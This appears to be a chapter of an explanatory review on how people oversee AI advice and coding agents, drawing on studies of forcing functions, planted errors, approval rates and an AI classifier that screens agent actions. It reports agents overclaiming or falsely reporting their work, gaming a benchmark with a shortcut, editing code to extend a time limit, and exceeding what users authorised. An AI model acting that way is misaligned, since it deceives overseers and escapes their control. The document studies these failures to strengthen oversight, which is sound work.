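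*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) turned this idea into a general rule that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. Fok and Weld compare useful explanations to the solution of a hard mathematical puzzle, which may take a long time to find but little time to check. In their view, whether an explanation reflects how the AI actually reached its answer is largely irrelevant to the person deciding.

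Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's recommendation. In all five where it did, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three it was also true when people saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, when the results were already published. It would be more convincing if independent judges who didn't know the results had done so.

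For the payment service, "the timing of the release contributed most to this diagnosis" describes the agent's reasoning but doesn't let the engineer verify the diagnosis. She can verify "All the failed payments went through one bank, whose certificate expired at 14:04" if she can open the list of payments and the certificate. A faulty release is harder to verify. The agent could offer to install release 47 on one server and compare that server's error rate with the others', so she could check the diagnosis before rolling back the whole service.

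A check that can confirm an answer may also fail without revealing the right one. If a suggested route through a maze crosses a wall, there may still be a valid route to the same exit. Similarly, if the certificate turns out to be valid, the engineer knows that the agent's diagnosis is wrong but still doesn't know the cause of the problem.

The rule seems to hold for language models too. According to *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people relied less on a model's wrong answers and more on its right ones when the answers came with sources. Adding sources takes little work if the agent already has the records, but the benefit depends on whether people open them and whether they are any good. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which users took the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. The shop could use ordinary software to confirm that each link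 leads to a real log entry, but someone still has to judge whether the entry supports the claim.

### Making people think before they accept

Cognitive forcing functions are steps that make people think before they can accept advice. Doctors have used checklists and diagnostic "time-outs" for this purpose. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tried three versions with AI advice:

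- People made their own decision first, then saw the advice and could change their minds.
- People waited 30 seconds for the advice to appear.
- People saw the advice only if they clicked a button to ask for it.

The 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals. They had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, then choose a substitute that was low in carbohydrates and similar in flavour. A simulated AI misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the meals. For the choice of ingredient, the results were as follows:

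| Choosing the ingredient | No AI | Advice and explanation shown at once | Forcing functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |
| Chose correctly when the advice was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose correctly overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

People followed wrong advice less often when a forcing function made them think first, but their overall accuracy barely changed, so they must have lost most of that gain by doing worse when the advice was right. The table implies that they chose correctly on about 72% of the meals with right advice when they saw the advice at once, and on about 67% with a forcing function. That would put d′, which measures how well they told right advice from wrong, at roughly 0.2 without a forcing function and 0.5 with one, so they became slightly better at this as well as more suspicious.

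Even that small improvement disappears for the full decision (the ingredient and its substitute together). Over-reliance fell from 30% to 26% with forcing, which was not a significant difference, and the same rough calculation gives a d′ of about 0.4 both with and without forcing. When the advice was wrong, people got 9% of the full decisions right with forcing and 3% without it, while people with no AI got 18% right.

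On average, participants in the experiment rated the forcing functions as more complex, but did not like or trust them significantly less. The experiment is often taken to show that people dislike designs that protect them, but that dislike appears in the correlations, where participants who performed better when the advice was wrong tended to rate the system they had used lower. An employer who chose a screen by asking staff which one they liked could therefore end up with the one that protects them least.

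Buçinca and colleagues also used a questionnaire on how much people enjoy mental effort to see who benefited. When the advice was wrong, both halves of the sample improved about equally on the ingredient alone. On the full decision, people who enjoyed effort went from 2% correct to 11%, while the others went from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. A screen that prompts engineers to look at the logs may therefore be most useful to those who would have looked anyway.

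The three forcing functions did not differ significantly in their effect, but they would take different amounts of time. With 100 reviews an hour, a 30-second wait would take up 50 minutes of every hour. Clicking a button to reveal the recommendation takes a second or two, though a busy engineer would probably click it every time without thinking. Asking for her own diagnosis first takes longest, so the shop might reserve it for rollbacks that affect every customer.

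An AI agent often shows its user a plan, which is harder to review than a single answer. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested two prompts for people reviewing such plans. One asked them to identify an assumption behind a step. The other asked them to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. The 214 participants reviewed plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article. The researchers planted an error in three of the plans: a wrong step, a missing step or several irrelevant ones. The drafts followed the plans, so each error also affected the draft. Participants then wrote feedback, and the researchers recorded whether they had noticed the error.

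People who saw the assumptions prompt missed the fewest errors, and people who saw the what-if prompt missed the most. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but neither differed significantly from people who saw no prompt, so the assumptions prompt may be no better than no prompt. People who saw both prompts did no better than those who saw none. Participants nevertheless found the what-if prompt more helpful.

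The analysis also has problems. People who saw the assumptions prompt gave the most accurate feedback in the raw results, but in a statistical model that adjusted for differences between people and tasks, their odds of giving accurate feedback were less than half those of people with no prompt. The model reverses the order of all four groups, as well as the comparison between tasks with and without errors. Swapped labels in the model would produce this pattern, but the paper does not explain it. Dropout was also unequal. The researchers assigned people to the groups in rotation, but 60 finished without a prompt and only 45 with the assumptions prompt. If the least patient people gave up, those who remained may have been more careful to begin with.

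*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) describes a milder way to make people think about a language model's answer, in which the model implies the answer without stating it. An agent might write that every failed payment went through one bank and that the bank's certificate expired just before the errors began. The engineer would have to read the evidence to work out the agent's conclusion. If the agent selected that evidence badly, she could still reach the same wrong conclusion.

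### Showing confidence and alternatives

An agent that says how sure it is can help people decide what to check. The reviews in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues show how useful an accurate confidence score could be. For the beer reviews, and likewise for the books, the researchers split the 50 reviews into two halves by the AI's confidence:

| AI's confidence | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
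| Higher half | 24 | 1 |
| Lower half | 18 | 7 |

Someone who checked only the lower half would review half the cases and seven of the eight errors. She would still have to check those cases rather than reject them all, because the AI was right in 18 of the 25. Suppose an agent's recommendations split the same way, and a five-minute check caught 80% of errors. A check would then save time in the lower half if a missed error wasted more than about 22 minutes, and in the higher half only if it wasted more than about 156.

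People may not use even a good confidence score well. The beer reviewers who saw the AI's confidence did better than the AI or people alone, but everyone in the study who saw a recommendation also saw a confidence score, so the study cannot show how much the score contributed. Buçinca and colleagues came closer to testing this with a design that added a statement of the AI's confidence to the explanation whenever the AI was unsure. People did not do significantly better with it than with the explanation alone.

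The score also has to be accurate, which means that about nine in ten of the recommendations an agent marks as 90% certain should be right. The classifier that Bansal and colleagues used gave misleading scores until they corrected the scores against cases with known answers. The shop could do the same with past incidents, but would have to repeat the correction whenever it changed the agent's model or data. Asking a language model to state its uncertainty in words is riskier. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that models at the time systematically failed to convey their uncertainty, which could lead people to rely on wrong answers.

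Some designers have highlighted the words in an answer that the model rated as improbable. This could draw attention to harmless word choices rather than errors, because a model may divide its probability between "expired" and "lapsed" while assigning a high probability to a false diagnosis. The general disclaimers that chatbots display are the same for every answer, so they cannot help anyone tell a right answer from a wrong one. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* warns that their effect on users' caution may not last either.

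Showing the case for a second answer is the closest these experiments come to Miller's evaluative AI. Bansal and colleagues gave some participants highlighted words for both a positive and a negative reading of each review, or arguments for the AI's two most likely answers to a logic question. In a pilot study, this made people less likely to follow the AI's mistakes than explaining only its first choice did, but it also helped less when the AI was right. In the main study, overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two kinds of explanation. Seeing the second case made people less willing to agree with the AI but did not clearly improve their judgement, and relatively few participants found it useful.

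The researchers then tried showing the second case only on questions where the AI's confidence was low. People agreed with the AI less often on those questions, as intended, but their overall accuracy did not improve. People who doubt the advice still have to work out the answer themselves, and the logic questions were hard.

These tests did not fully test Miller's idea, because participants still saw a recommendation, which Miller would withhold. The weight-of-evidence method that Le, Miller and colleagues tested is closer to what he proposes. They found a slight rise in under-reliance, which suggests that people became more cautious in general, but caution alone would not explain the gain in accuracy.

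### Experience of failure, pay and accountability

Some remedies change people's preparation or incentives without changing the interface. One is to let people see an aid fail during training, as Bahner, Hüper and Manzey did with some participants in 2008. In the later experiment by Manzey and colleagues, a single early failure made students much less likely to follow a wrong diagnosis.

Those students kept using the aid and checked it more thoroughly, which suggests they were better at telling good advice from bad. The shop could run a similar exercise with little effort. Each new engineer could handle a simulated outage in which the agent confidently recommends the wrong rollback, and then see which log entry would have exposed the error. Without a practical way to check the agent's advice, though, the engineer might only learn to distrust it.

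The timing of the exercise would matter too. Manzey's students faced the second wrong diagnosis within the same session, whereas an engineer might not see one for months. The shop could repeat the exercise every quarter with a different kind of failure, so that she does not learn to look only for expired certificates.

Paying people for accuracy gives them a reason to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues offered 114 people either one cent or 50 cents for each hard maze they solved, and over-reliance was lower at the higher rate. In their statistical models, the highlighted route had more than twice the effect of the fiftyfold increase in pay. The comparison is rough, since each person experienced both rates of pay but only one kind of advice, but it suggests that making checks easier can work better than paying for them. They report the effect of pay only on over-reliance, so the higher rate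 may also have made people more suspicious of right answers.

Bansal and colleagues also paid participants for accuracy, with a bonus they could not earn just by copying the AI, but explanations still did not help. A reward can motivate people to look at the evidence, but they must also be able to tell from it whether the advice is wrong.

Accountability might work in a similar way without the money, although Mosier's group tried to make some pilots more accountable and found no significant effect. The effect probably depends on what people have to justify. An engineer has a reason to examine the logs if her manager will ask what she saw there, but if her manager will only ask why she overruled the agent, her safest course is to approve.

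Time pressure and productivity targets can undo the benefit of a good interface. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) argues that they make it socially and mentally rational to go along with the machine. Spatola also reports that in his own experiments, people came to rely more on systems that gave direct answers than on systems that supported deliberation, and that this reliance later made them miss even obvious errors. He gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unclear. If he is right, a trial lasting an afternoon could miss the main harm of showing recommendations, which would build up as the engineer got used to them.

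### Planted errors

The shop can plant errors to find out whether a new screen works for its own engineers. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that an engineer who misses one could take a break, change tasks or get more training. They also list warning signs that the shop can look for without planting errors, such as reviews getting shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or an engineer no longer asking for more information when the stakes rise.

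Planted errors measure only how often the engineers reject wrong recommendations. If they reject 70% of the planted errors on a new screen and 50% on the old one, they may have become better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones, or they may be rejecting more of everything. The shop also needs to know how often they reject correct recommendations. To measure this, it can include past incidents for which it knows the right remedy. It can then calculate d′ for each screen from the two rejection rates.

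Such a comparison takes more data than a manager might expect. For a standard test with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between detection rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of planted errors needed on each screen is about

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

For rates of 50% and 70%, *n* is about 90. If an engineer reviews 100 proposals an hour and one in 50 is a planted error, she would need 45 hours on each screen. The shop could split the work among several engineers, but would then need somewhat more data to allow for differences between them. To detect a smaller improvement, from 50% to 60%, the shop would need about 380 planted errors on each screen.

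The errors also need to vary. Ghosh and colleagues used three kinds, but each appeared in only one task, so nobody can tell whether people missed an error because of its kind or because of the task. The shop could plant several examples of a wrong cause, a missing step and an unnecessary step, and put each kind in both simple and complicated incidents. It might find that a breakdown of payments by bank helps the engineers catch wrong causes but not missing steps.

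An engineer who learns that she approved a planted error has seen the agent fail, much like Manzey's students, and will probably check more carefully for a while. The measured detection rate may therefore be higher than the rate among untested engineers. To estimate the difference, the shop could test half its engineers every week for three months and not test the other half, then plant the same errors for both groups in the final week. If the regularly tested engineers caught many more of these errors without rejecting more correct recommendations, the shop would have good reason to keep planting errors as training.

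## What happens when people oversee AI agents

A company can plant errors in its AI agent's proposals to learn how well its engineers catch them. Researchers and one AI developer have run similar tests on people who use coding agents, which write and run software. Interviews, fieldwork and usage records add some detail about what people do outside of tests.

This evidence helps show how far the findings from cockpits and diagnostic aids apply to AI agents. In the older experiments, people could usually check the machine against something it had not produced. Pilots could feel the ice in the aircraft's motion, and the students in the space capsule could use gauges to check whether a diagnosis was right. An AI agent may have written the code and its tests, and reported that the tests passed, so its overseer often has to work out what would count as an independent check.

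### Defects that passed the tests

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each produce six short Python functions with a coding agent that edited their files directly. The agent's code was correct in two of the six tasks. In another two, it had a visible defect that made automatic checks fail and came with a comment pointing to the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect that broke one of the written requirements but passed the checks. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The researchers told them in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

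Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 39%. When they left one in place, they usually thought the code was fine. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence that it met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. The researchers traced how far participants got with each defect:

| How far the participant got | Silent defects |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
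| Checked in a general way, for example by rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Looked into a specific risk, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect without recognising it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In one task the agent had to add up a member's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A participant could expose the error by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero. Asking the agent to "check the code" might well have missed it.

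Of the 43 failures here, 34 came from people who never produced the decisive evidence, although most of them had done some checking of their own. In the capsule, by contrast, more than half of the students who followed a wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed. The difference is probably that the capsule had a fixed set of relevant readings, while a programmer has to think of the right test. Showing evidence beside the approve button doesn't help if nobody has run the test that would produce it.

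More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. An engineer who has used the shop's agent daily for a year may therefore be no better at catching its mistakes than a new colleague who knows payments equally well.

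After participants saw how their first three solutions had done, they fixed 51% of the silent defects in the other three, up from 28%. They did extra checks about as often as before but recognised many more of the defects. Everyone received this feedback, so practice may explain some of the gain.

A visible failure may also have made people more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of the 24 silent defects that came right after a visible one, but only 1 of the 11 that had a correct task in between. This is weak evidence, because the 11 cases came from six people and the paper's overall totals imply one more success than these figures include. In Manzey's second experiment, students who had seen the aid fail once kept checking carefully for the rest of the session. Those students had seen the aid give a wrong diagnosis, but in this study the automatic checks had caught the visible defect,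 which could have made the checks look more trustworthy.

Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the defects they caught and 5.8 minutes on those they missed. Fixing a defect takes time, so the difference does not prove that slower people notice more. But participants also went without typing for a larger share of the time on successful tasks (62%, against 43% on unsuccessful ones), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Managers who judge engineers by how busy they look could therefore easily reward the wrong ones.

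The 39% is a poor guide to any particular kind of work, because participants fixed 75% of the defects in the billing task and 8% in another. One participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and not worth more effort. Everyone used the agent, so the experiment also did not measure how many such mistakes participants would have made, or missed, in code they wrote themselves.

### The shortcuts developers take

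Professional developers say they rely on similar checks. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 of them in July and August 2025. All used coding agents at work at least weekly, and 12 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

The developers did much of their oversight before the agent started a task. They wrote standing instructions, listed things the agent must never delete, and worked through plans with it. They also broke large jobs into small pieces that they could test separately. Few watched the agent at work, probably because it finished small pieces quickly. Correcting an agent halfway through a task was also difficult. One developer found that the agent did not recover even when given the right information, and had to stop it, rewrite the request and start again.

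Most of what they said about oversight concerned reviewing finished code, which they found hard because they had not written it. Each correction made the job longer, since the agent might change other parts of the code while fixing one fault, and they had to review everything again. To save time, they used four shortcuts. The examples in the right-hand column show how each could fail at the online shop:

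| Shortcut | How it could mislead the engineer |
|---|---|
| Treating the plan as a record of what the agent did | The plan was to roll back one server, but after an error the agent rolled back all of them |
| Treating passing tests as proof that the code is correct | No test covers customers who pay twice in one day |
| Looking over the output quickly | The summary is tidy, but the agent also changed a spending limit in a file she did not open |
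| Trusting the agent in unfamiliar areas | She has never renewed a certificate and cannot tell that the agent chose the wrong one |

In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, every silent defect passed the checks, which shows how the second shortcut fails. The fourth shortcut is the hardest to avoid. One developer reviewed every line of a feature written in a programming language they had not known a month earlier, found that the code "looked legit", and shipped it. The developer made a real effort to check, but could catch only the mistakes a newcomer would recognise.

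The developers took these shortcuts only in some of their work. One read and approved every line of code for serious systems, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. This is roughly sensible if checking takes a lot of effort and errors in a prototype do little harm. We can't tell from the interviews how well the developers judged which work needed care, or how many errors they missed. Dhanorkar and colleagues also note that the tasks were fairly small, so longer ones may need more monitoring than these developers did.

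### What approval rates can show

For a long time, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked users by default to approve its commands and file changes. Users approved 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic account, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave 93%.

It is tempting to read such figures as automation bias, but a careful person also approves nearly everything if nearly everything deserves it. If a share *r* of requests deserve approval, and the overseer approves a share *s* of those and catches a share *d* of the others, her approval rate is

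*r* × *s* + (1 − *r*) × (1 − *d*)

Three very different overseers can reach 97%:

| Overseer | Requests that deserve approval | Good requests approved | Bad requests caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Catches most bad requests | 95% | 100% | 60% |
| Rejects 3% at random | 97% | 97% | 3% |

Users also influence which prompts they see, so the 97% covers only the requests that still reached a person. About half of the people using the command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to cover almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission prompts switched off.

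Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them, so they don't approve everything they see. But a plan is partly a proposal about what to build, and people may reject a safe one because they want something else. The gap between 39% and 3% therefore doesn't measure how much more carefully they read plans.

Measuring the detection rate requires knowing which requests are bad, so Anthropic had a research vendor give 1,053 paid testers a coding job in which one permission prompt per session was changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If testers also refused 3% of harmless commands, the rate at which ordinary users refuse prompts, their d′ fell from about 0.9 to about 0.2, which would mean that by the end they could barely tell dangerous commands from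 safe ones.

This is much stronger evidence of inattention than the approval rate. But Anthropic used it for a commercial purpose, to justify replacing the prompts with a classifier, a model that decides which actions may run. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in an environment set up for the study, with none of their own projects at risk, and might have been more careful on their own computers.

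Anthropic compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a severe harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. This comparison is harder to interpret because users chose how to work, and those who chose manual approval may have had riskier jobs.

Experienced users rely less on approval prompts. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, a share that rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. A turn is the period from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving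 every step to intervening when something goes wrong.

That reading is plausible, but people don't always interrupt because they have caught an error. They supplied missing technical context or corrections in only 32% of interruptions, and in 17% they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they correct the agent in about 3% of turns, and nobody knows how many turns needed correcting. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have differed from other users at the start.

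The agent can also start an exchange itself. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. These questions help when the agent is unsure, but they don't protect against an agent that is confidently wrong, such as one that blames release 48 and never considers the certificate.

### The agent's account of its own work

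The full record of an agent's work is usually too long to read, so the engineer has to rely on the agent's own account. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a single question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The messages totaled 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read.

Agents' reports on their own work are often wrong. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) tested agents on jobs that required them to read a set of files, such as reviewing them for defects. Agents left at least one required file completely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of these incomplete runs ended in a misleading report. If every model had skipped files at the average rate, 40% to 65% of all runs would have ended that way.

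In some of these reports, the agent claimed a complete review, although its own record contradicted the claim. In others, it did not mention what it had skipped. The second kind is harder for an overseer to notice because every sentence in the report can be true. An agent that writes "I checked the payment logs and found errors starting after release 48" may have left the bank's replies unopened, and nothing in the message would prompt the engineer to ask about them. Agents that overclaimed were more likely to miss planted defects than agents that had touched every file.

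False reports also occur in ordinary use. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) analyzed developers' conversations with coding agents and found reports of actions that never happened, success that the agent had not achieved and checks that covered less than the agent claimed. The analysis could find a false report only if a developer objected to it, so it probably missed the most convincing ones. A report can also go out of date. If an agent correctly reports at 14:10 that all tests passed and then keeps editing the code, that report may be false of the version it finishes at 14:20.

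The same paper cites a recommendation to tie status reports to the commands the agent ran, the changes it made to files and the resulting state of the system. For a rollback, the engineer would see the version number from each server, not one written by the agent. Such records can confirm that the agent took an action, but they are less useful for showing what it failed to consider, unless the report also lists the sources it was supposed to open.

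Unlike a warning light, prose can also persuade. An agent can argue that a command is safe, that the user has in effect already agreed to it, and that a failed check does not matter. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people took a chatbot's fluent style as a sign that it was accurate. Anthropic designed its classifier around a similar worry. The classifier sees only the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, not the agent's messages, so that the agent cannot persuade it to approve a bad action.

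When Anthropic included the agent's messages and the output of its tools, the classifier did worse on cases where the agent had overstepped. Anthropic thinks a record without this material is easier to read and leaves less room for the agent's framing. The test changed both kinds of material at once and used a model rather than people as the reviewer, so it cannot show how much the agent's arguments would sway an engineer. Still, the result makes it risky to assume that reading an agent's reasons helps a reviewer judge its actions.

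### A second model as reviewer

Some overseers ask another AI system for a second opinion. One developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed gave two agents the same request and felt more confident when their answers agreed. Agreement is weaker evidence that the answers are correct if the agents tend to make the same mistakes.

Suppose a failure has two possible causes, and two agents each identify the right one in 90 of 100 incidents. If their errors are independent, an answer they agree on is right about 99% of the time. But if they use similar models or read the same incomplete logs, they might both be wrong in six incidents and both right in 86. An answer they agree on is then right only about 93% of the time, little better than one agent alone. The engineer can't tell from the agreement itself whether the agents' errors are independent.

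Anthropic's classifier illustrates how a reviewer can repeat an agent's error. It runs on an Anthropic model and reviews agents that also run on Anthropic models. Anthropic tested it on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and it let 17% of them through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change does not authorise an agent to overwrite the project's shared history. The agent had presumably interpreted the request too broadly, and the classifier then did the same.

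People and models can also miss the same dangers. In the study with 1,053 testers, the classifier missed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers caught six of those. They would have caught about 16 if their errors had been unrelated to the classifier's. The commands the classifier missed were probably less obviously dangerous, which would have made them harder for people to catch too. Adding the testers' refusals to the classifier's blocks would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

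Those testers were unusually inattentive, so an alert engineer might contribute more. But the result shows why the shop should measure the errors she catches in actions the reviewing model has already passed. If the model stops all the easy errors, her detection rate on planted errors in general would overstate her contribution.

### A right answer from a wrong method

People can at least test what coding agents produce. Passi and Singh studied a computational biology laboratory where a correct-looking answer was not enough. Its biologists and computer scientists were building standard tasks to find out whether agents such as Claude Code and Codex could analyse data in a way that scientists would accept.

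One task used videos of fruit flies under a light that went on and off. The agent had to calculate each fly's average speed with the light on and with it off, then average the results across the flies. Its figures were within the permitted margin of error, so it passed. When the team reviewed its method, they found that it had used a single fly to represent the whole group.

Suppose five flies move at 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 millimetres a second. Their average speed is 8, and an agent that used only the third fly's speed would also report 8, though any other fly would have given the wrong answer. Someone who checks only the final figure would approve this analysis and might then trust the same method on the next set of flies.

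Passi and Singh call this kind of review post-hoc auditing, which means reconstructing an agent's actions after it has finished. They distinguish it from real-time monitoring, in which people watch and intervene while the agent works, and from steering, in which people set the agent's instructions and limits beforehand.

One example of monitoring is a plot of a walking fly's front legs. The left and right legs alternate, so the two lines should rise and fall in opposite phase, and a scientist can see at a glance if something has gone badly wrong. But the plot still looks plausible if an agent attaches every label to the wrong frame. This happens when the agent mixes up programming languages that number the first frame of a video 0 with those that number it 1. The scientist needs to know about this mistake to look for it.

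The example shows a useful way to check an analysis partway through, but the team did not watch its agents continuously. Even though its members were specialists studying the agents, they relied mainly on auditing the outputs and records afterwards.

People in the laboratory disagreed about how to steer the agent. A short prompt gave it the goal and the data and let it choose the method. A long prompt also supplied intermediate steps and helper functions, which left less room for error but did part of the agent's work in advance. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the short prompt and cost more to run with the long one. The engineer has the same choice. She can tell the agent to check every certificate before proposing a rollback, but if she has to list every possible cause, she has done most of the diagnosis herself.

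This fieldwork took place in one laboratory and does not show how often agents take such shortcuts or how often scientists miss them. It is useful because it shows that "Is the result right?" and "Did the agent do this properly?" can have different answers, even when the result is a number that anyone can check.

### Approving the plan, each step or the result

An overseer can review an agent's work at several points, and each lets her catch different errors:

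| What she reviews | What she can catch | What she is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| The plan, before work starts | A misunderstood goal, a missing step, access the agent does not need | Departures from the plan and problems that appear later |
| Each step, before it runs | A dangerous command, or one that nobody authorised | Harm from several steps that look safe separately, and steps the agent leaves out |
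| The finished result | Failure to do the job, if she runs the right test | A bad method that happened to work, and side effects she does not look for |

Reviewing the plan is the easiest way to stop the agent from doing the wrong job. If the agent plans to roll back release 48 without looking at the bank's replies, the engineer can add that step before the agent changes anything. But her approval covers only what the agent intends to do. Passi and Singh describe an incident with The AI Scientist, a system Sakana AI built to automate research. When its experiments exceeded their time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. A sensible plan would not have revealed this. A reviewer could have seen the edit by checking each step, but might have missed it by reading only the finished results.

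Reviewing each step gives the engineer her last chance to prevent harm, but it also requires the most attention, and the testers' performance after 50 prompts suggests that attention runs out quickly. She also sees each action without much of its context. Turning off the alarm for duplicate charges could be reasonable during maintenance, and so could rolling back to release 47, but together they would let the shop charge customers twice without anyone noticing. To catch this, she has to remember that the alarm is off when the rollback request arrives, perhaps 40 prompts later.

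She could avoid the prompts by watching the agent and interrupting it instead of approving every step. Experienced users of Claude Code seem to do this more. But it protects the shop only if she notices trouble before the agent acts, and she probably won't if it deletes a file in less than a second while she is reading the previous line.

Reviewing the result lets her test what matters to customers. She can make a payment through each bank and check the accounts of customers the old release charged twice. A good test can reveal an error regardless of what the agent wrote in its plan or report. However, participants fixed only 39% of the silent defects when they reviewed finished code, and the fruit-fly analysis would have passed any check of the final figures. By this stage the agent may also have done something irreversible.

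Such actions may be rare enough for a person to examine one by one. In a sample of nearly a million tool uses by agents, Anthropic estimated that 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If the shop's 50 agents had the same mix, eight of their 1,000 actions an hour would be irreversible, and the engineer could review them all in 16 minutes at two minutes each. Claude classified the actions for this estimate, often with little information about what happened next, and the share may well be larger for payment software. Reversible actions can also do harm before anyone reverses them. The shop can refund a double charge, but by then a customer may have missed a rent payment.
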